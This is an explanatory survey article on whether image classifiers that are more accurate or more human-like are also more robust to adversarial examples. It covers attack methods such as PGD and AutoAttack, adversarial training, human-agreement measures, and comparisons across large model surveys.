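# Do accuracy and agreement with human judgements go with robustness to adversarial examples?

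## How are accuracy, robustness and human agreement measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to see, yet the model misclassifies the object, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied this effect for more than a decade, mostly in image-recognition models, and no defence so far eliminates it. Much of this work is motivated by the hope that models that are more accurate, or closer to human judgement, will also be harder to fool. To test this, researchers must measure the same set of models for accuracy on ordinary images, resistance to attack, and agreement with people. Each can be measured in several ways, which do not always rank models in the same order.

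### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue brightness), and returns a score for each category. The category with the highest score is its answer. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm uses labelled images to adjust the parameters and lower the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Older networks are mostly convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. Many newer ones are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others.

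Most of the test images come from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as frog, ship and truck. The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has about 1.3 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. Its 1,000 categories include many narrow ones, such as individual dog breeds. Models commonly process ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly.

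The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern that changed each number in the image by only 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled the altered copy a gibbon, as the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) states.

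Goodfellow and his co-authors also offered a reason why such small changes are enough. A unit in the network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Each shift is tiny, but a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, and all the shifts raise the sum. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can cope with grainy photographs and still fail on a much fainter, carefully chosen pattern.

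Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs, such as those in the ImageNet-A dataset, that researchers picked because existing classifiers got them wrong. A score on them therefore measures accuracy on hard images and gives little direct evidence of resistance to attack.

### Budgets and scores

Any classifier will fail if an attacker may replace the whole image, so a robustness test has to limit how much the image may change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the size of a change is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker may change a few pixels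 a lot or many pixels a little.

With pixel values running from 0 to 1, common ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and common ℓ2 budgets are 0.5 and 3, respectively. An ℓ2 budget of 3 lets an attack turn three black pixels fully white or shift all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by about 2/255 each. Researchers use both norms as imperfect proxies for whether a change is too small to matter to a person.

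Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change an attack finds within the budget. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a classifier f and a change δ, the ideal quantity is

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Since δ may be zero, the unaltered image is one of the inputs tested, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A real attack may miss a change that would have fooled the model, so the robust accuracy that researchers report is an upper bound on the true value.

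Perturbation tolerance is the size of the smallest change that alters a model's decision, averaged over images, with no budget fixed in advance. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, measured it for 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they ran a short attack at many budgets, used binary search to find approximately the smallest one that changed the model's decision, and recorded the ℓ2 distance between the clean and attacked images. Here too, a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, because it misses smaller changes that would have worked.

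Two models can have the same perturbation tolerance but different robust accuracy. Suppose models A and B classify the same four photographs correctly. The smallest changes that cause a misclassification have ℓ2 lengths of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 for A, and 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for B. Perturbation tolerance, the mean of these lengths, is 1.0 for both. When changes of length up to 0.5 are allowed, robust accuracy is 25% for A and 100% for B. When changes of length up to 2 are allowed, it is 25% for A and 0% for B.

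The choice matters most for ordinarily trained models, which are trained on unattacked data with no defence. At the usual budgets, a strong attack fools them on almost every image, so their robust accuracies are all near zero and can't be used to rank them. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) used much smaller ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.25/255 to 1/255, to spread out the scores. Perturbation tolerance spreads them out without requiring a choice of budget, but it doesn't measure how well a model performs at a particular budget of interest.

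### How an attack searches

Nobody can try every change within a budget. What an attacker can do, given access to the network, is compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for each number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow's panda attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses this once and moves every number by the full ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the workhorse of the field, takes many smaller steps:

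1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the range a pixel can take. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

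In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the network's parameters and L for the loss, one round under an ℓ∞ budget is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at 100 in the original image can reach 108 in four steps, and the projection returns it to 108 after any further upward step. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole pattern of changes to length ε.

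A search of this kind climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. To see how much that matters, Mądry's group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that an attack relying on gradients alone would not do much better than PGD. The restarts are good evidence for this in the networks they examined, which were trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not in networks whose gradients are useless to the search.

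Some networks make gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist, so they look more robust than they are. This problem is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy that kept 79.67% under a variant of PGD, which would have made it by far the most robust model in their comparison at that perturbation budget. The network's scores were so large that it gave the correct label a probability very close to 1. The gradient of the loss then rounded to zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's answers, and the measured robustness fell sharply. Under a fuller set of attacks, robust accuracy was 40.22%.

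That fuller set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks that fail in different ways. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, halving it when progress stalls. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that inflating the scores cannot hide the gradient. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another category. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and measures their effect on the model's scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

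Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, excluding those with a random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It has since become the standard test, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, ranks its entries by it. For a model without gradient masking, AutoAttack's extra attacks change the result little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a large defended transformer with 79.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 63.9% under 100 rounds of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

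### Training against the attack

The defence behind that last model, and behind most that have survived testing, is adversarial training: attack the training images afresh at each step and train the network on the attacked versions. Mądry and his co-authors wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change to an image x with label y, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels, and in the outer minimum the defender chooses the parameters θ that make the average as small as possible. In practice, the two steps alternate. PGD attacks a batch of images, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters on the attacked batch. PGD then has to start again, because the network has changed and the old attacks may no longer work.

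If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no change within the budget could fool the network. Real networks fall well short of that. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 rounds of PGD, and Croce and Hein measured 44.04% when they tested the published model with AutoAttack. The small difference suggests that the robustness was real. The method also takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a training step with a ten-round attack at nine times the compute of an ordinary step. The formula also constrains the network only within the budget around each training image, and not directly on images further away, which matters when comparing networks with people.

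### Agreement with people

Human agreement is a general term here for how closely a model's judgements match people's. Its measures compare different things: which images a model gets wrong, which images it treats as similar, which features it uses, or how its inner workings relate to brain recordings.

Error consistency concerns mistakes. Two observers may both be right 90% of the time and still stumble on entirely different pictures, and accuracy alone would not reveal it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore record for each image only whether each observer was right or wrong, and count how often the two match (both right or both wrong). Some matches come from chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, the expected share of matches is

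c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the observed share of matches in excess of this, divided by the largest excess there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a model is right on 80% of images and a person on 90%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so they would match on 0.74. If they actually match on 0.80, then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. In a set of 100 images, the model makes 20 mistakes and the person makes 10, and they are both wrong on 5 images, compared with the 2 expected by chance.

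A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means that the two tend to err on different images. A value of 1 means identical patterns of success and failure, which these two observers could never reach because they make different numbers of mistakes. Even if all ten of the person's mistakes were among the model's 20, they would match on only 0.90 of the images, and κ would be 0.16 / 0.26, about 0.62. So κ still depends somewhat on accuracy, even after the correction. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the accuracies are equal, κ is the probability that one observer copies the other's response rather than responding independently. Geirhos and his co-authors found an average κ of 0.331 between pairs of people on one difficult set of images, and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a common convolutional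 network.

Similarity judgements do not involve right answers at all. In the usual version, the triplet or odd-one-out task, a person looks at three images and picks the one that fits least well with the others. To get a model's choice, researchers take the list of internal activations that each image produces, compute how similar each pair of lists is, and treat the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one. The score is the share of triplets on which model and person choose alike, with one third as the level of chance. This is one way of measuring representational alignment, the similarity between a model's internal representations and those of people or animals. (The word "alignment" has nothing to do with the model's values here.)

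A third kind of test uses cue-conflict images, which are the difficult images in the Geirhos study. An algorithm makes them by putting the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin on the outline of a cat. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A model that answers "cat" 30 times in 100, "elephant" 50 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 30/80, or 0.375. People mostly go by shape, so a higher shape bias is considered more human-like.

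A model can also give the right answer while relying on the wrong part of the picture, such as the grass behind a cow. ClickMe is a collection of maps, gathered from human participants, of which parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures matter for recognising the object. The maps tend to pick out the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars. Researchers compare them with maps computed from a model's gradients, which show where changing the pixels would affect the answer most. Linsley and colleagues applied the same idea to attacks by calculating the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the strength of the attack at each point and the human map. A high value means the attack had to disturb the parts people look at.

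The last group of measures comes from brain recordings, and the main tool is an open platform called Brain-Score. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT Quest's *brain score* page. Its neural tests mostly use recordings from macaque monkeys in four areas along the object-recognition pathway: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Researchers typically show the same pictures to the animal and the model, fit a linear formula that predicts a neuron's response from the activations in one layer of the model, and then test the formula on pictures not used in the fitting. The score for a neuron is the Pearson correlation between its predicted and actual responses, which measures from −1 to 1 how well the two follow a straight line. The score for a brain area is the median over its neurons, as *Brain-Like Object Recognition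 with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes.

Brain-Score now includes much more than neural benchmarks. Hoak and colleagues used 105 of its benchmarks, divided into neural, behavioural and engineering groups. The behavioural group includes error consistency on many kinds of distorted image. The engineering group measures accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual images, not agreement with people, so an overall average that includes it is partly an accuracy score.

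### Noise ceilings

People disagree with one another, and a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. No model can predict this variation, so a model's score should be compared with the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the variation, rather than with a perfect score.

For brain recordings the arithmetic is fairly simple if each repetition consists of the same signal plus independent noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling on the correlation, for a response averaged over n repetitions, as

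√( S / (S + V/n) )

where S is the variance of the signal and V the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, a model that captured the signal perfectly would correlate at only 0.71 with a single repetition, and at 0.95 with an average of ten. Nobody observes the signal without the noise, so the ceiling is itself an estimate, and the same authors found that the common estimators come out too low in various settings, which makes models look closer to the ceiling than they are. Brain-Score reports scores relative to the ceiling. A sample result in the Brain-Score documentation has a raw score of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076, which is the raw score divided by the ceiling and then squared. Readers who expect a correlation may find such numbers strangely small.

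Researchers can estimate the ceiling on agreement with human choices by predicting one person's answers from other people's. Reznik and colleagues did this using controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently disagree about them. They showed the images to 60 participants, with ten people choosing between two categories for each image. For a lower bound on the ceiling, the researchers predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine and were right 85.9% of the time. For an upper bound, they used the majority of all ten and were right 88.1% of the time, a slightly inflated figure because the majority included the answer being predicted. A model that matched individual participants on 86% of trials would therefore do about as well as any model could.

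Error consistency also has a ceiling, which can be well below 1. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average κ of 0.489 between pairs of people in an experiment with ten observers, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a κ of 0.4 against people is therefore only somewhat below the human average, though its score looks poor on a scale that ends at 1.

A correlation across models can show that models with high scores on one measure, such as clean accuracy, tend to have high scores on another, such as robust accuracy. This is enough to predict one score from the other among similar models. It does not show that raising the first would raise the second, because the models also differ in size, training data, architecture and training method, and any of these may affect both scores. Researchers sometimes report a partial correlation, which is the correlation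 that remains after removing the linear effect of a third quantity, but they can only do this for quantities they have measured.

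## Are more accurate models harder to fool?

Researchers who compare ordinarily trained models disagree about whether the more accurate ones are easier or harder to fool. In 2018, a team that tested 18 ImageNet classifiers reported that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. In 2023, a team that tested 283 models reported the opposite, and a larger comparison has since supported that result. The models changed a great deal over those years, but so did the attacks and the way robustness was scored.

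### The trade-off reported in 2018

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 convolutional networks from seven families, dating from 2012 to 2017. The oldest was AlexNet, whose success in the 2012 ImageNet competition made neural networks the dominant approach to image recognition. It classified 56.9% of the validation images correctly. The most accurate was NASNet, whose architecture came from an automated search, at 82.7%.

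The team drew 1,000 validation images at random, dropped those that a model already got wrong, and attacked the rest. Their main attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker picks a wrong category at random and has to push the image into it, which is harder than causing any mistake. They used an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, which is close to PGD, under the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ2 norm they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slow but strong method that jointly minimises the size of the change and a penalty for missing the target category. They ran a binary search over each attack's settings to find the smallest change that worked. They also computed CLEVER, an attack-independent statistical estimate of the smallest change that could fool the model.

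On all three measures they reported a trade-off. For the ℓ∞ attack, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they fitted the line

average change needed = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy)

Here 1 − accuracy is the error rate, so the change needed to fool a model falls linearly with the logarithm of its error rate. AlexNet's error rate of 0.431 gives about 0.038, and NASNet's 0.173 gives about 0.011, less than a third as much. Each halving of the error rate reduces the change needed by about 0.02. Su and colleagues warned that designers who pursue accuracy alone may end up with fragile networks. They suggested a possible reason: a model that has learned to tell similar dog breeds apart must react strongly to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

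A more accurate model classifies more of the hard images correctly, so the attack on it includes harder images, which may be easier to turn into errors. To check whether this explained the trend, the team repeated the analysis on the 327 images that all 18 models got right, and the trend held.

The fitted line is weaker evidence than it looks. The team fitted it to only six of the 18 models (AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet), chosen because they lie on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other model in the set was both more accurate and more robust. Along such a frontier, a more accurate model has to be less robust, because otherwise it would beat its neighbour on both counts and the neighbour would not be on the frontier. Selecting the models this way would therefore produce a downward slope even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across the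 full set, so only the line's steepness and logarithmic shape are findings.

The trend is less clear when the other 12 models are included. MobileNet-0.50, a small network designed for phones, has 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's, yet it was among the easiest to fool. The robust end of the line depends on AlexNet and the two VGG networks, which are early and fairly simple designs. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's family mattered more than its size. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool them and were usually more accurate. ResNet accuracy, for example, rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. So within those families, the more accurate networks tended to be slightly harder to fool, the opposite of the paper's main finding.

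### The reversal in larger surveys

Linsley and colleagues took most of their 283 models from a public library of pretrained networks. They list 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers and 15 hybrids. The remaining 18 are probably the 14 "harmonized" networks (trained to use the image features that people use) and four adversarially trained networks that they also tested. An attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer. At each budget, they ran ℓ2 PGD once, with only three steps, on 1,000 images, each from a different category.

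Across these models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and perturbation tolerance was 0.70. The team reported that the pattern also held for ℓ∞ attacks, with a correlation of 0.72, but their appendix gives the same number for the correlation between ℓ2 tolerance and ℓ∞ tolerance. The most accurate model, a very large transformer called EVA-giant, had 89.57% accuracy. Its tolerance was about the same as that of ResNet-50 networks that the team had adversarially trained, and it was about 22 percentage points more accurate.

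It is harder to say how much of this is due to accuracy. Vision transformers tolerated significantly larger changes than convolutional networks did, and many of the most accurate models in the survey are transformers, so some of the 0.70 may reflect the difference in architecture. An attack with only three steps is also weak, so the measured tolerances may be too high. As a check, the team ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 50 convolutional networks and 50 transformers, using 100 images. Tolerance under the two attacks correlated at 0.71, which is high enough to preserve the broad ranking, though individual models can move a good deal within it.

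A second result from the same survey points the other way. Linsley and colleagues compared each successful attack with a ClickMe map, which shows the parts of the picture that people rely on. Overlap between the two fell as model accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.53 across models. The average overlap score was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79% accuracy, and −0.15 for EVA-giant, so attacks on EVA-giant tended to fall on the background rather than the object.

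The team thinks this matters because it affects what people would notice in the attacked picture. If the attack has to wreck the monkey's face to fool the model, a person will have trouble recognising the monkey too, which defeats the purpose of the attack. If the attack only disturbs the leaves behind the monkey, a person may dismiss even a visible change as irrelevant noise. On this view, a model can need larger changes and still be easy to fool in ways people would dismiss. The argument is reasonable, but the team did not show the attacked pictures to people, so the overlap score is only a proxy for what people would notice.

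Feng, Linsley and colleagues reported the same two trends in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, the 2025 workshop version of the survey, but framed them differently. They now describe perturbation tolerance as a standard "minimum-norm" measure of robustness. In 2023 they had treated adversarially trained models as a partial exception to the trade-off, but they now present adversarial training alongside harmonization as a way to improve both tolerance and overlap. They still found that only the harmonized models kept their ImageNet accuracy.

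In a second large survey, *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 326 ImageNet models at a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using both the one-step fast gradient sign method and ten-step PGD. They divided the accuracy under each attack by the model's clean accuracy, so that more accurate models wouldn't start with an advantage, and took the geometric mean of the two results. A score of 0.2 means, roughly, that the model keeps a fifth of its correct answers under attack.

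They too found a statistically significant positive rank correlation between accuracy and robustness. Their set includes some adversarially trained models, but these are more robust and less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, so they could only have weakened the correlation. Individual models follow the trend loosely. ResNet-50, with 76% accuracy, scored 0.03 for robustness, a standard vision transformer with 81% scored 0.18, and ConvNeXtV2-B, a recent convolutional network with 87%, scored 0.28. But EVA02-B, with 88%, scored only 0.21, and a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scored 0.32 with the same accuracy as ResNet-50.

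### Why tolerant models still score near zero

Hesse and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on their models. The mean robustness score dropped from 0.2 to 0.04, and almost every model without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy. They report that the significant correlations also held under AutoAttack, though the two robustness scores ranked the models rather differently (rank correlation 0.64). So a more accurate model can tolerate larger changes to an image than its predecessors and still misclassify nearly every image in a standard test.

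The two facts fit together once robust accuracy is drawn as a curve. For each image, let r be the size of the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, with r = 0 if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which r is larger than ε. Plotted against ε, it starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls towards zero. The average of r over all images is then exactly the area under this curve:

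perturbation tolerance = average of r = ∫₀^∞ robust accuracy(ε) dε

Suppose an older model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 75% with no attack to zero at a budget of 1/255, and a newer model's falls, also in a straight line, from 85% to zero at 3/255. The areas under these curves are ½ × 0.75 × 1/255 = 0.375/255 and ½ × 0.85 × 3/255 = 1.275/255. On average, the newer model tolerates changes 3.4 times as large, which is a real improvement. But both models have zero accuracy at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so all the gain lies at smaller budgets, like those that Hoak and colleagues used.

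The Linsley survey's scores are good for ranking models, but they don't show how robust the best models are in absolute terms. The survey gives a search range that stops at 10 but reports average tolerances as high as 23.95, so the two numbers are apparently in different units. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores how close EVA-giant comes to withstanding a perturbation of a particular size.

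In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured how the accuracy of 55 ImageNet models fell under AutoAttack as the perturbation budget grew. They used 1,000 validation images and a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each image. Among the ordinarily trained models, some of the more accurate ones lost accuracy fastest, including three transformers, Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-24, with clean accuracies between 82% and 84%. The original vision transformer, ViT, was the architecture most robust to large perturbations, although its versions trained only on the standard ImageNet set classified 74% to 76% of clean images correctly.

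Some of the curves therefore cross. Swin-B is much more accurate than ViT with no attack but less accurate at larger budgets, so which model is more robust depends on the budget tested. Earlier, one group had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another had found no difference, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different budgets the groups used. These differences are small compared with the effect of adversarial training. At 4/255, the adversarially trained models in the same benchmark keep between 31% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack.

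### More data and larger models

Recent gains in accuracy have come largely from bigger networks and bigger training sets. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, examined whether these also make models harder to fool by comparing 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong once the image changes. On average, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters.

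Larger models usually get more data, and in this set the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of model size barely changed, at 12.5 points, while the effect of data shrank to less than half a point. So the figure behind the popular reading of the study, that more data makes models more robust, mostly reflects model size. Zimmerli and colleagues defend the separate fits by arguing that nobody trains huge models on tiny datasets in practice. That is a fair description of the field, but it doesn't help to separate the two causes.

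There is a larger problem with using these numbers here. The six kinds of "attack" in the study were:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- two types of geometric pattern laid over the picture, like those in some captchas;
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another photo collection;
- ImageNet-C, a set of images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage;
- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the ImageNet categories.

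These tests measure how well a model copes with distorted or unusual pictures, not with adversarial examples in the usual sense. None of them uses the model's gradients to find its worst case, and the authors set no limit on the size of a change. The authors say that someone still has to check whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

However, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation across their 326 models between robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to the damage in ImageNet-C. For example, the largest model in DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn from unlabelled pictures, had the lowest attack success rate in the Zimmerli study, 10.3%. But when Hesse and colleagues attacked a mid-sized DINOv2 model with gradients, it scored 0.12 for robustness, below the standard vision transformer's 0.18, even though it was four percentage points more accurate.

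Liu and colleagues found that training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of 14 million pictures in about 21,000 categories, had an inconsistent effect on adversarial robustness. It raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 84.6% and made the model more robust. It raised Swin-B's accuracy from 83.4% to 85.1% but made the model less robust. Self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels before the final training, also gave mixed results. MAE raised ViT-B's accuracy to 83.6% but reduced its robustness, especially at large budgets. MoCo v3 made ResNet-50 slightly less accurate but more robust.

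### Comparing the surveys

| Study | Models | Attack | Score | Result as accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 18 convolutional networks, 2012–2017 | Targeted, iterated gradient sign and Carlini-Wagner | Average size of the change | Easier to fool, along a frontier of six models |
| Linsley and colleagues | 283 networks of many types, up to 2023 | Untargeted, three-step ℓ2 PGD | Average smallest change found | Harder to fool (0.70) |
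| Liu and colleagues | 55, including adversarially trained ones | AutoAttack | Accuracy at every budget | No single direction among ordinarily trained models |
| Hesse and colleagues | 326, including some adversarially trained ones | One-step gradient sign and ten-step PGD at 8/255 | Share of clean accuracy kept | Harder to fool |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | 36, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images | Distortions that ignore the model | Share of correct answers lost | Not tested directly; larger models lost fewer |

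Much of the disagreement between the first two rows is probably due to when the models were built. AlexNet supplies the robust end of the 2018 trend, but it is not on Linsley and colleagues' list. Vision transformers, which did not exist in 2018, supply the robust end of the 2023 trend. The two teams also measured robustness differently. Su and colleagues divided ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels because their models took images of different sizes. Linsley and colleagues report plain distances, which can make a model that takes larger images look more robust. Neither team rescored its models by the other's method, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

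A correlation across hundreds of dissimilar models is hard to interpret. Comparisons between closely matched models are more useful, and Hesse and colleagues provide several. Each row below compares models trained in one way with models of the same or nearly the same architecture trained in another. The last two columns give the share of clean accuracy that models keep under attack.

| Change in training | Models on each side | Clean accuracy | Gradient sign and PGD | AutoAttack |
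|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k data, convolutional networks | 14 | 82% → 84% | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| ImageNet-21k data, transformers | 16 | 81% → 84% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 25 | 81% → 84% | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images together | 13 | 80% → 82% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| A longer, modernised training recipe | 19 | 79% → 80% | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

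Average accuracy rises in every row. Under the weaker attacks, robustness usually rises with it, and in the last row it almost quadruples for a single point of accuracy. A reader who saw only that column would conclude that the modern recipe works nearly as well as adversarial training, which scores 0.52 on the same test. Under AutoAttack, the apparent gain nearly vanishes, while the adversarially trained models score 0.68. (They do better under the stronger attack, so AutoAttack presumably ran at a smaller budget than 8/255. The ordinary models collapsed anyway.)

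In the AutoAttack column, robustness rises slightly with accuracy in two rows, stays the same in two and falls in one. The positive correlation in the big surveys may still fairly describe how the smallest change needed to fool a network has grown from older networks to newer ones. But for two ordinarily trained models of the same generation, a few extra points of ImageNet accuracy are a poor guide to which would better resist a strong attack, and at the usual perturbation budgets neither is likely to resist it at all.

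## How much accuracy does training for robustness cost?

A classifier must be trained for robustness to withstand attacks at the usual perturbation budgets, and adversarial training nearly always makes a network less accurate on clean images than ordinary training would. Among adversarially trained networks, though, the more accurate ones tend to be more robust.

### The same architecture, with and without adversarial training

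*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) reports that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has 76.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same table has 64.0% clean accuracy, 12.5 points lower, and 35.0% robust accuracy. Two other adversarially trained versions are worse on both measures, and the weaker has only 55.6% clean and 26.2% robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well the training was done.

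On CIFAR-10, some adversarially trained networks have nearly the same clean accuracy as ordinary ones, but extra training data may account for part of this. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, has 94.8% clean accuracy. Adversarially trained versions have clean accuracies between 87.1% and 93.7%, and robust accuracies between 55% and 68% at 8/255. One of the most robust, from 2023, has 92.4% clean accuracy, about 2 points below the ordinary model, but it was also trained on a large number of computer-generated images, and the ordinary model presumably was not. A deeper network of the same kind, WideResNet-34-20, was adversarially trained without extra data and reached only 85.3% clean accuracy.

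At the milder ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a robust WideResNet-28-10 trained on generated images reaches 95.2% accuracy, slightly above the ordinary model. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses 96.0% as the ordinary accuracy of the same architecture, a figure from the paper that introduced it, which puts the robust model 0.8 points behind. The gap is small enough that whether robust training appears to lower accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison.

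Bunzel made such comparisons for nearly all of the 186 robust models in four RobustBench tables. He found a published accuracy for an ordinary model of the same architecture in about half the cases, and used a related architecture for most of the rest. The table below includes only the direct matches. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average change in clean accuracy | Range |
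|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points | −15.8 to −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −20.5 to +0.4 |

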